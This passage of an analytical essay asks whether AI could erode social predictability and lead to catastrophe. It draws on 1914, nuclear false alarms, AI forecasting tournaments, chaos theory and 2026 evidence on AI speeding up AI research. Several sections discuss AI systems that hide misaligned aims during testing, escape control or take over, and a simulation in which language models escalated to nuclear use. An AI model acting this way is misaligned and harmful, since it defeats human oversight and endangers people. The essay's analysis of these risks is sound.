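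The most damaging mistake was misjudging what the war would be like. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes a growing belief in Europe that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. Bethmann Hollweg expected a "brief storm". Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, had predicted in the 1890s that rapid, accurate gunfire would drive soldiers into trenches along enormous fronts and make the next great war long and murderous. Policymakers ignored him, as Lehmann recounts. Some nine million soldiers died, and by the end of 1918 the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian monarchies had all fallen. If their rulers had foreseen this, they would surely have accepted almost any compromise over Serbia. In Fearon's model, they set c far too low.

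Investors were no better prepared. The historian Niall Ferguson found that bond prices in London hardly reacted to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June and fell sharply only near the end of July. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July. This shows how little warning the public had, but a war that a few leaders had knowingly chosen could have surprised investors just as much.

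Historians still disagree about how far the leaders of 1914 intended the war. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted it. In *July 1914 revisited and revised*, Williamson (2014) traces the belief that Germany was fully responsible to the war's first weeks and thinks this belief is now eroding. The title of Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) suggests leaders who did not see where they were going. Blainey holds that no war is accidental and that only its length, its bloodiness and the defeat are unintended.

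Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all of the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, and thinks the paradox exposes limits in the bargaining theory. Two rivals cannot both be losing ground to each other, so if Snyder is right, at least one of them was badly wrong. Good Authority, a political-science website, attributes the paradox partly to the mistaken belief that attacking was the best form of defence. Levy challenged Snyder's claim in a published exchange, Snyder and Levy (2015), in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?*

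Whichever account is right, European society was still predictable in July 1914. Employers paid wages, courts sat and trains ran to timetable. Perhaps a few dozen ministers, generals and diplomats made the forecasts that failed. A catastrophic war therefore doesn't require a general loss of predictability, and AI could make such a war more likely by confusing only the few people who decide whether to fight.

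### Deciding in minutes

Leaders in 1914 had days to think, but officers watching for a nuclear attack have only minutes and rely heavily on what they already believe about the other side. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he expected the United States to start a war with far more missiles.

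How seriously an officer should take a warning of attack depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. An officer who puts the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 100,000 should raise it to about 1% after a warning, because false alarms are a hundred times as common as attacks. With the same sensors and a rival no more hostile, an officer who has lost all sense of what the rival might do, and cannot put the chance below one in a hundred before the warning, should raise it to about 91%.

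Lost foresight could lead to a catastrophic war with only armed rivals and imperfect sensors, both of which already exist. This makes it closer to a risk in its own right than to a risk factor. But a 91% belief that missiles are coming is not enough by itself to justify firing, because a government confident that its submarines would survive can wait and see. The danger therefore depends on how much each side thinks it would lose by waiting.

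Fearon's model includes this pressure too. With p at 0.55 and c at 0.1, suppose striking first would raise either side's chance of winning by 0.08. A now needs at least 0.53 to refrain from attacking, and B will concede no more than 0.57, so the range of workable deals shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes a war by itself, or that it did in 1914, but it leaves less room for all the other errors.

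### AI and military strength that nobody can count

A government can count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but it can't judge the quality of the rival's software that way. A state that proves it can break into an enemy's networks also shows the enemy what to repair. Japan faced the same kind of problem in 1904. AI could therefore lead states to form conflicting estimates of strength and to make the hidden investments that worry Debs and Monteiro. It might also improve intelligence gathering enough to bring estimates closer together.

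Recent work on AI and security is mostly about the fear of a coming shift in power. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Mitre and Predd (2025) argue that the race for human-level AI could cause instability whether or not anyone succeeds. States' beliefs about whether such AI is feasible, and about the advantage of getting there first, could matter as much as the technology. This fits Powell's model, in which the declining side attacks because it expects a shift that has not yet happened.

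In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that fear of this kind could keep the peace. They describe a standoff in which any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that this would work only if rivals could see one another's projects fairly well. If a dangerous project looks like an ordinary one from outside, governments may sabotage on suspicion. Sabotage also seems likely to bring the attacker only small losses, and under Powell's condition low expected losses make an early strike attractive. Whether the losses stayed small would depend on how the victim responded, which governments would also have to forecast.

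Nuclear weapons may limit how much unpredictability raises the risk of war. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) doubt that AI will soon let a state escape nuclear retaliation. The state would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile launchers at once, or intercept the missiles fired by those that survived. If they are right, the expected damage from all-out war stays very high, and most of the models above predict peace. The risk is that a government comes to believe it can escape retaliation, as governments in 1914 believed the war would be short.

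*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI systems behave in a simulated crisis by having three language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. In each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and one model that was restrained in games without a deadline escalated sharply when it faced one. Simulated leaders don't risk losing real cities, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how often real crises would go nuclear. The effect of the deadline is more worrying, because armed forces want AI largely to decide faster.

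### Catastrophe through chaos

The best-known scenario in which confusion is central to an AI disaster comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. His 2025 personal essay *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes what he considers the typical way AI would lead to catastrophe, though not the most likely future overall. He compares the atmosphere to the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion of 1914.

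The scenario assumes very fast progress, with AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027 and billions of systems with superhuman abilities at work throughout society by 2030. The step from AI that transforms the economy to AI far beyond human ability still takes between six months and three years. The scenario also assumes that at least three developers are within six months of one another, and that each new technique leaks to the others. Developers can control their systems well enough to gain a great strategic advantage from them, but do not know how to control the much stronger systems that come next. Governments have passed no major safety laws, and responsibility is split unclearly between the companies and the armed forces.

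Five dangers then grow at once: war between states, a malicious group using AI to cause mass harm, a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and an AI system escaping control. Everyone is under time pressure and behaves understandably given their incentives. They fail to coordinate, and at least one of the dangers ends in an irreversible catastrophe. Hobbhahn finds the story unsatisfying because he cannot say which danger will lead to the catastrophe.

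That last kind of unpredictability, an analyst's inability to name the danger in advance, does no harm by itself, since the people inside the scenario could each know exactly what threatened them. To find out how much their own lack of foresight contributes to the harm, one can imagine that every company and government correctly predicts what the others will do.

Much of the danger would remain even with accurate predictions. Hobbhahn's executives already understand their incentives very well, but they race because none of them can trust the others to stop. Accurate predictions would only confirm that the others won't. This is a commitment problem like the one Powell describes. A country or company that wanted to seize power would still want to, and developers who could predict everything their rivals would do would still not know how to control the next system. A rival that foresaw another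 side gaining a decisive advantage would have a stronger motive to strike early.

Foresight would improve other parts of the scenario. Governments would be less likely to start a war by mistaking a warning for a bluff or an exercise for an attack. They could also put their limited staff and money into the danger that would come first, which matters a great deal when five are growing at once. So losing foresight makes the scenario worse, and it might be the deciding factor in whether a war starts, but most of the danger comes from rapid growth in what AI can do. If the same growth took thirty years, the companies would still be rivals, but governments would have time to learn what each new system did before the next one arrived.

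## How AI could make society harder to predict, or easier

Premise 2 is that AI could make it much harder for people to predict one another and their institutions. It could do this in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. But AI systems have also become very good forecasters, which might make society easier to predict.

### When past data go out of date

Most forecasts rely on the past, so they get worse if conditions change faster than forecasters can collect new data. Suppose a college surveys its bookkeeping graduates every year to find out what share of them have jobs, and chance typically makes a single survey wrong by about 6 percentage points. If the true share never changes, averaging nine surveys cuts the typical error to 2 points, because the chance errors partly cancel out. Now suppose the true share falls by 4 points a year. When the college forecasts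 next year's share, the last nine surveys are on average five years out of date, so their average is about 20 points too high. Using only the latest survey would be better, but the typical error would still be about 7 points.

A society can change fast and stay fairly predictable. If the fall were perfectly steady, the college could forecast it by extending a line through its survey results. The college would have serious trouble forecasting only if the speed or direction of change kept shifting.

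The clearest evidence that forecasters are falling behind comes from forecasts of AI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. One such surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander reports that the best forecasters have underestimated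 AI every year.

Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described progress speeding up towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That is a fairly modest error. Simply extending a trend has sometimes worked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters on the institute's own test in November 2026, and this had probably happened by July.

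These forecasts all concern technology, and they show that good forecasters can misjudge it when it advances quickly. But its effects on jobs, law and war also depend on how quickly firms and governments adopt it, and may be easier or harder to foresee than the technology itself.

### What only the companies know

Outsiders also struggle to forecast AI because a few companies do much of the important work and publish only part of it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared well-known forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. The comparison covered the longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Extrapolations from public tests gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

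Todd and Naam can both be right, because AI can improve faster than most people expect on tests and still struggle with the messy work of a real research department. An employer deciding whether to train bookkeepers needs to know how well AI handles messy work, and she can only guess until companies release figures on it. Company leaders forecast relatively well in Todd's comparison, which fits this explanation, though they can also help their forecasts come true by spending more. Governments could reduce this secrecy by requiring companies to publish more.

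### Software that decides for people

People can predict a decision without understanding how it is made. Nearly everyone knows what a cash machine will do, for example, though few understand how it works. Prediction becomes difficult when decisions depend on reasons that people cannot follow.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose repayments would take less than a third of her income. An applicant can work out in advance whether she will get the loan. The bank then replaces this rule with an AI system that weighs hundreds of details and approves 60% of applicants. An applicant who knows only that rate can predict her own result little better than by tossing a coin. The bank may now predict who will repay better than it ever has, even though its customers have become less able to predict its decisions.

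Customers could regain some ability to predict the system's loan decisions by comparing their results with friends', unless the bank retrained the system every few months. Unusual cases would still be hard to predict from past decisions. Lawyers facing a new kind of case, for example, learn much more about how a judge will decide it from her written reasons than from a list of her past verdicts. However, this argument is based on how such systems work, and there seems to be little direct measurement of whether people find AI decisions harder to predict than human ones. The bank could also let applicants test the system before they apply, which would be hardly possible with a busy loan officer.

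Systems that react to one another can produce more surprising results. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price a biology book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%, and the book passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but each seller knew only its own.

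AI systems can also make society harder to predict by acting alike. Suppose that each of 1,000 small investors has a 10% chance of selling a share on a given day. If they decide independently, the number who sell will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If they all follow the same AI model, either everyone sells or nobody does. Each investor is as predictable as before, but the market is much less so, except to someone who can run the same model first. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an American regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal share-price movement on correlated orders from small investors' AI agents. This is only a guess, due to be graded in 2027. The report also forecasts that Visa or Mastercard will adopt a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents, which would make those agents easier to plan around.

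### How people react to what they expect

People can also change society by acting on what they think AI is about to do. Jedlička objects to the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues partly because they leave out such reactions, so that each harm makes the others worse and nothing counteracts them. He attributes this omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it.

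This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that resistance might fail because a state with AI-run security forces would no longer depend on its citizens' cooperation. But Jedlička is right that they say little about the conflicts that might arise while the state still needs that cooperation.

Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could redirect events, including how people interpret AI. A mistaken view of AI can have real effects, just as depositors' doubts can bring down a sound bank. He thinks whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. An economist with perfect data on AI and jobs could therefore still misjudge the political response.

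People who share an interpretation may then organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on the technology, facing a bloc of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the campaign by American film and television writers for protection against AI. He adds that AI now often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

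Early choices can also be hard to reverse, a problem economists call lock-in. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a long dispute between railway companies over track width, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects decisions about training data, or whether to release AI models openly, to have similarly lasting effects. He thinks the European Union, China and the United States will make different choices because their laws and institutions differ so much.

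Finally, people may grow attached to AI systems or rebel against them. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. He also cites research on reactance, the urge people feel to restore a freedom they think they are losing. The same AI tutor might lead one teenager to defend AI and another to oppose it.

All this may not make society harder to predict. Before 1846, a British engineer could not be sure which railway gauge would become standard, but afterwards he could plan for decades. Resistance can also steady a society. If voters reliably punished governments for sudden job losses, firms could expect such losses to stay limited. Resistance disrupts forecasts most when it comes late and all at once, as in the revolutions that Kuran studied.

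The extreme case is the break in social dynamics that Jedlička calls a social singularity. He reserves the term for the point when people's responses to an expected technological singularity become strong enough to redirect AI's development, use or regulation, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays do not count. A social singularity could happen long before AI reaches any technical threshold. It might prevent AI from ever reaching one, in which case people's response to the forecast of a technological singularity would have made the forecast false. Or governments might ignore the warnings, and a technological singularity would follow anyway.

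Jedlička concludes that AI futures are "more volatile and more historically contingent" than the gradual accounts imply. He does not argue that losing foresight would itself be the catastrophe, and a social singularity need not involve losing it. If frightened governments agreed to stop building more powerful AI and kept to the agreement, that would fit his definition, but the nineteen-year-old choosing between bookkeeping and welding could choose with more confidence than before.

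Jedlička's historical examples, which he uses only to suggest recurring patterns, are good evidence that people often resist new technology but weaker evidence that resistance changes its course. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also links the printing press to the Reformation and, more tentatively, to the Thirty Years' War, which began more than 160 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible. So much else happened in between that it is hard to judge how much the press contributed to the war. And because he looks mainly at technologies that came before an upheaval, his examples cannot show how often new technology leads to one. To estimate that, he would also have to count technologies that were not followed by upheaval, such as refrigerators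 and bicycles.

Jedlička admits he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. Without one, they can explain almost any outcome after the fact. For example, attachment could explain why the public embraced AI, and reactance could explain why it rejected AI, but he doesn't specify when to expect each. He gives good reasons to distrust any single, smooth projection of the future, but he doesn't estimate how much harder forecasting will get.

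### AI systems as forecasters

In the Financial Times column *Is the world becoming more predictable?*, Thornhill (2026) argued that it may be, in some areas. The best AI-assisted seven-day weather forecasts are now as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980, and he asked whether political and economic forecasts might improve similarly. His main example was Vico Technologies, an AI forecasting company. By 19 February 2026, its system gave an 89% chance that the United States would attack Iran by the end of March, compared with 63.5% on the prediction market Polymarket. The attack came on 28 February. Vico's Brier score is 0.012 and the market's is 0.133 (lower is better). But any forecasting company can point to a success, so tournaments with many questions are better evidence.

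ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasting, uses two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. It takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and these more often concern one-off events that require judgement to forecast.

AI models passed the general public on ForecastBench well before they caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. At that point, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to the institute's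 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this. The main objection in its *Not So Fast* is that the human forecasts date from 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it accepts that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. Superforecasters quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that many questions favour AI because they depend on access to data. They also warned that if enough systems try, one will eventually succeed by luck. If ten systems each had a 10% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed.

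The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same new questions to AI systems and to ten of its best human forecasters. In spring 2026 the two teams shared 99 questions, on subjects from elections to petrol prices, all with answers due by the end of May. Most asked for the probability of an event, and the rest for a number or a choice among several options. The AI team's score on a question with a yes-or-no answer is

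100 × ln(AI team's probability / human team's probability),

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. To show what the scores mean, the last column of the table gives the probability the AI team would have put on the actual outcome if the humans had put 70% on it.

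| Season | AI team's average score | AI team's probability if the humans gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The humans' leads in 2026 are too small to distinguish from luck. In the spring, the AI team was ahead on numerical questions and behind on the others, though the samples were small. Four of the ten humans individually beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

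AI systems have also done well in open competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) says that their improvement changed his mind. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. On 20 August 2026, an AI system led the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and AI systems, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard supports his revised view.

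AI now matches the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions about world affairs. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only make society harder to predict. But the tournaments compare AI with people, and the two could also tie in a world that nobody could forecast. If the best answer to every question were 50%, all competent forecasters would get the same score. The tournament questions also cover short time spans, and no current AI system has a record of forecasting 25 years ahead, as a few of Tetlock's specialists do. Metaculus instructed its own AI forecasters to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sound advice for most questions today but would be bad in the hypothetical country.

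The results are also weaker for policy foresight, which depends on conditional questions, such as how a tax cut would affect unemployment. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts there think AI is still behind the best humans. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister about cause and effect. For example, a bad economy may be more likely after an opposition victory because voters may elect the opposition when the economy is already failing, even if the opposition does no harm. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and observe the result, which governments cannot do with real policies.

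### What chaos rules out

In a chaotic system, small forecasting errors keep growing, so better AI cannot extend the forecasting horizon indefinitely. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this would limit even a superintelligent forecaster. Weather is chaotic, and detailed forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a historical average.

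If an error doubles every D days, then

horizon = D × log₂(largest useful error / initial error).

Suppose that weather errors double every two days, and that the largest error a useful forecast can have is 32 times the initial one. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so forecasts are useful for up to ten days. Measurements twice as precise would allow one more doubling, which adds only two days. If errors began to double every day instead, that limit would fall to five days, and forecasters would need measurements 32 times as precise to get back to ten.

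If societies behave this way, AI that speeds up trading, lawmaking or military decisions might shorten the forecasting horizon by more than AI forecasters could lengthen it. But chaos is much harder to prove in a society than in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that markets are probably somewhat chaotic and that some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, though much is not.

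Chaos also leaves averages predictable in many cases. Anyone can forecast that Paris will be warmer next July than in January, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular July day. Likewise, the nineteen-year-old only needs to know whether bookkeepers generally find work, not which firm will hire her. Heninger and Johnson point out that even averages become unpredictable if the pattern of the chaos itself changes chaotically. That is the dangerous case for premise 2, and whether AI could bring it about is an open question.

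Some readers of their essay objected that an intelligent agent can steer instead of predicting. A pinball player cannot tell where the ball will be after several bounces, so a good one avoids hitting it into the most chaotic parts of the table. But a chaotic system needs constant correction, so steering works only while the player can react faster than things go wrong. Officials who rely on muddling through face the same limit.

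### Borrowed foresight

AI might become able to predict social change well while most people could not. In a footnote, Jedlička imagines a superintelligent system that predicts upheavals nobody else expects, and perhaps triggers or steers them. In a milder version, people who could no longer predict the future themselves would consult AI, as they now consult a weather service.

They could do this only if they had access to good forecasts. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, an optimistic essay, predicts that everyone with an internet connection will soon be able to call on hundreds of elite forecasters. The gap between specialised systems and ordinary chatbots looks small. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, cites an estimate that specialised forecasting software was nine months ahead of general AI models, and by November Alexander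 put the gap at about six months. But *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* also notes that someone whose forecasts are consistently a few per cent better than most can make billions on the stock market, which is a strong reason to keep the best forecasts private. Secret forecasts could be more dangerous between rival states, because they could give each side a different estimate of who would win a war.

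People can check a forecaster without understanding its methods by comparing its predictions with what happens, but this works only for events that happen often. Suppose one AI system puts the chance of war between two countries at 1% a year, and another puts it at 3%. Thirty years of peace would have a 74% chance if the first were right and a 40% chance if the second were, so even that long a peace would not settle which was right. A forecaster with a good record could also be manipulated later. Thornhill describes "LLM grooming", in which powerful interests feed false material to AI models to distort their answers. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, recommends a different check, which is to ask who is making a prediction, on what evidence, and who gains if others believe it.

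AI forecasters may be relying on people's forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, they receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters on the site had scored worse than that price and that none had clearly beaten it. If people stopped making forecasts because machines did it for them, the machines might lose one of their best sources of information.

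Even honest and accurate forecasts might not be enough to help people plan. If a perfectly calibrated AI system gave bookkeeping and welding the same 50% chance of leading to a job, the nineteen-year-old would have no reason to choose one over the other. A system that recommended welding to every student could make its own forecast wrong, because too many welders would compete for the same jobs.

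Farmers have benefited from weather forecasts for generations without understanding meteorology. They have some protection against bad forecasts because the weather does not react to the forecast, they can check it every day, and hardly anyone profits from misleading them. People who depended on AI to forecast the behaviour of their employers, courts and neighbours would have much less protection.

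### Too much predictability

A government could make society more predictable by using AI to watch everyone. Véliz calls surveillance and prediction "the two most effective methods of social control", and warns that believing predictions uncritically amounts to obeying in advance. A prediction can therefore control people even if it has no basis. If citizens believe that software will identify anyone who attends a protest, they may stay at home and make the official forecast of quiet streets come true. Véliz also suggests that democracy's struggles are linked to the spread of digital technology, but the timing alone is weak evidence that one caused the other.

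East Germany's security service had to rely on informers and paper files. A state with AI could analyse every message and journey for signs of who was close to joining the opposition. Even if chaos in the human brain prevented exact predictions of what people would do, it would give them little protection, because the police would need only a list of likely organisers.

Surveillance might also make the evidence it collects less reliable, by giving people more reason to hide their opinions. Others would resist because of the surveillance itself, a response known as reactance. Jedlička notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, or even settle a society's path permanently. Mass surveillance could therefore lead to a long calm that ends in a sudden collapse, or to a permanent dictatorship. People living under a permanent dictatorship might predict their own lives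 very accurately, but Ord gives such a regime as an example of an existential catastrophe. A government that watched everyone to restore its foresight could therefore cause a worse disaster than the one it was trying to prevent.

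## Sudden jumps in AI capability as the rival account

Companies that build AI also use it in their research. If AI speeds up that research, the next system arrives sooner and may speed it up again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and most accounts of a sudden jump in AI capability depend on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes an early version of this argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

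Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" happen, but it might not. The next improvement could be so much harder to find that progress slows even though better machines are looking for it.

### When each gain helps with the next

Suppose a single number measures what an AI system can do, and doubling it for the first time takes 12 months. Each doubling makes research s times as fast, because better AI does more of the work. But the next doubling takes h times as much work, because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. Each doubling therefore takes h/s times as long as the one before.

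If s is 2, the result depends on h:

| h | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 113 years |

When h is 1.5, the doublings never add up to more than 48 months, so the formula gives infinite capability after four years. A real system would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments before then, but it might become much more capable first. When h is 3, progress slows down even though AI doubles the speed of research every time. So whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the research gets harder as well as how much AI accelerates it.

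### Catastrophe without lost foresight

In the usual story, a company builds a system that does AI research better than its staff. The system's aims differ a little from the ones the company intended, but nobody notices because it behaves well in tests. It helps design its successor, which helps design the next, and within months no human can check the work. By the time the difference in aims matters, the system is too capable for anyone to stop. Thorstad cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the prediction that such systems could make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will". In another version, the systems obey the few people who control them, and those people use them to seize power.

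Kaj Sotala argued in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that AI systems could plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. In that case, employers might keep paying wages on time and courts might keep enforcing contracts until the week of the takeover. People's everyday expectations would be accurate almost to the end, and the failure of those expectations would cause none of the damage.

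Foresight could help prevent a takeover, since governments that saw it coming might agree to stop it. The takeover would still be a separate disaster from the failure to forecast it, just as a flood is separate from a bad flood forecast, even though a good forecast saves lives. People can also foresee a takeover and be unable to prevent it. If an employee correctly predicts that her company's next system will escape control, her prediction does little good if the company ignores her and its rivals are building the same thing.

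### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in its research organisation were by then doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday. But people still did nearly all the high-level planning, and they had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

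A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

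Such differences matter because the slowest part of a job limits how fast the whole job can be done. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could do at most twice as much research. Thomas Kwa used similar reasoning on LessWrong to argue that a large rise in Anthropic's code output need not mean an equal rise in research. He noted that others at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, disagreed.

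METR has also produced the strongest evidence of acceleration. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the pace on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check how it reached that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

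Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because researchers find better algorithms and partly because companies train them with more computing power. If algorithms normally account for half of progress and only they speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

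√(labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power unchanged, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect that during 2027 AI systems working alone will be worth more to a company than the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts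 at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. They depend only partly on AI speeding up its own development, because extending the recent pace, with no further acceleration, also leads to automated researchers by the end of 2027.

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

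The two statements may describe different months, since AI was improving quickly throughout the autumn. They could also both be true of the same period. If research gets harder at the same rate as AI speeds it up, AI can make a large contribution while progress stays steady, as in the table when h is 2, because progress would have slowed without it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found an earlier acceleration. After the first "reasoning" models came out in September 2024, the best score on its index of AI capability rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This looks more like the effect of one invention than of a feedback loop, because the rate of improvement rose once and then held steady. Epoch AI adds that the acceleration may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check, since reasoning models learn best when a computer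 can check their answers.

Naam's sceptical case rests on the same weakness. He also found that the original AI 2027 scenario implied task lengths more than a hundred times those OpenAI and Google had measured in their own research. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. But task length was still growing, even on Naam's figures, and Lifland and colleagues now rely more on METR's estimate of the overall pace than on task lengths.

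There is good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026, and it is strongest for Anthropic. The evidence that the speed-up will keep growing is much weaker, because a company could double its pace for a year after adopting an excellent new tool, even if the tool brought no further gains.

### Thorstad's objection

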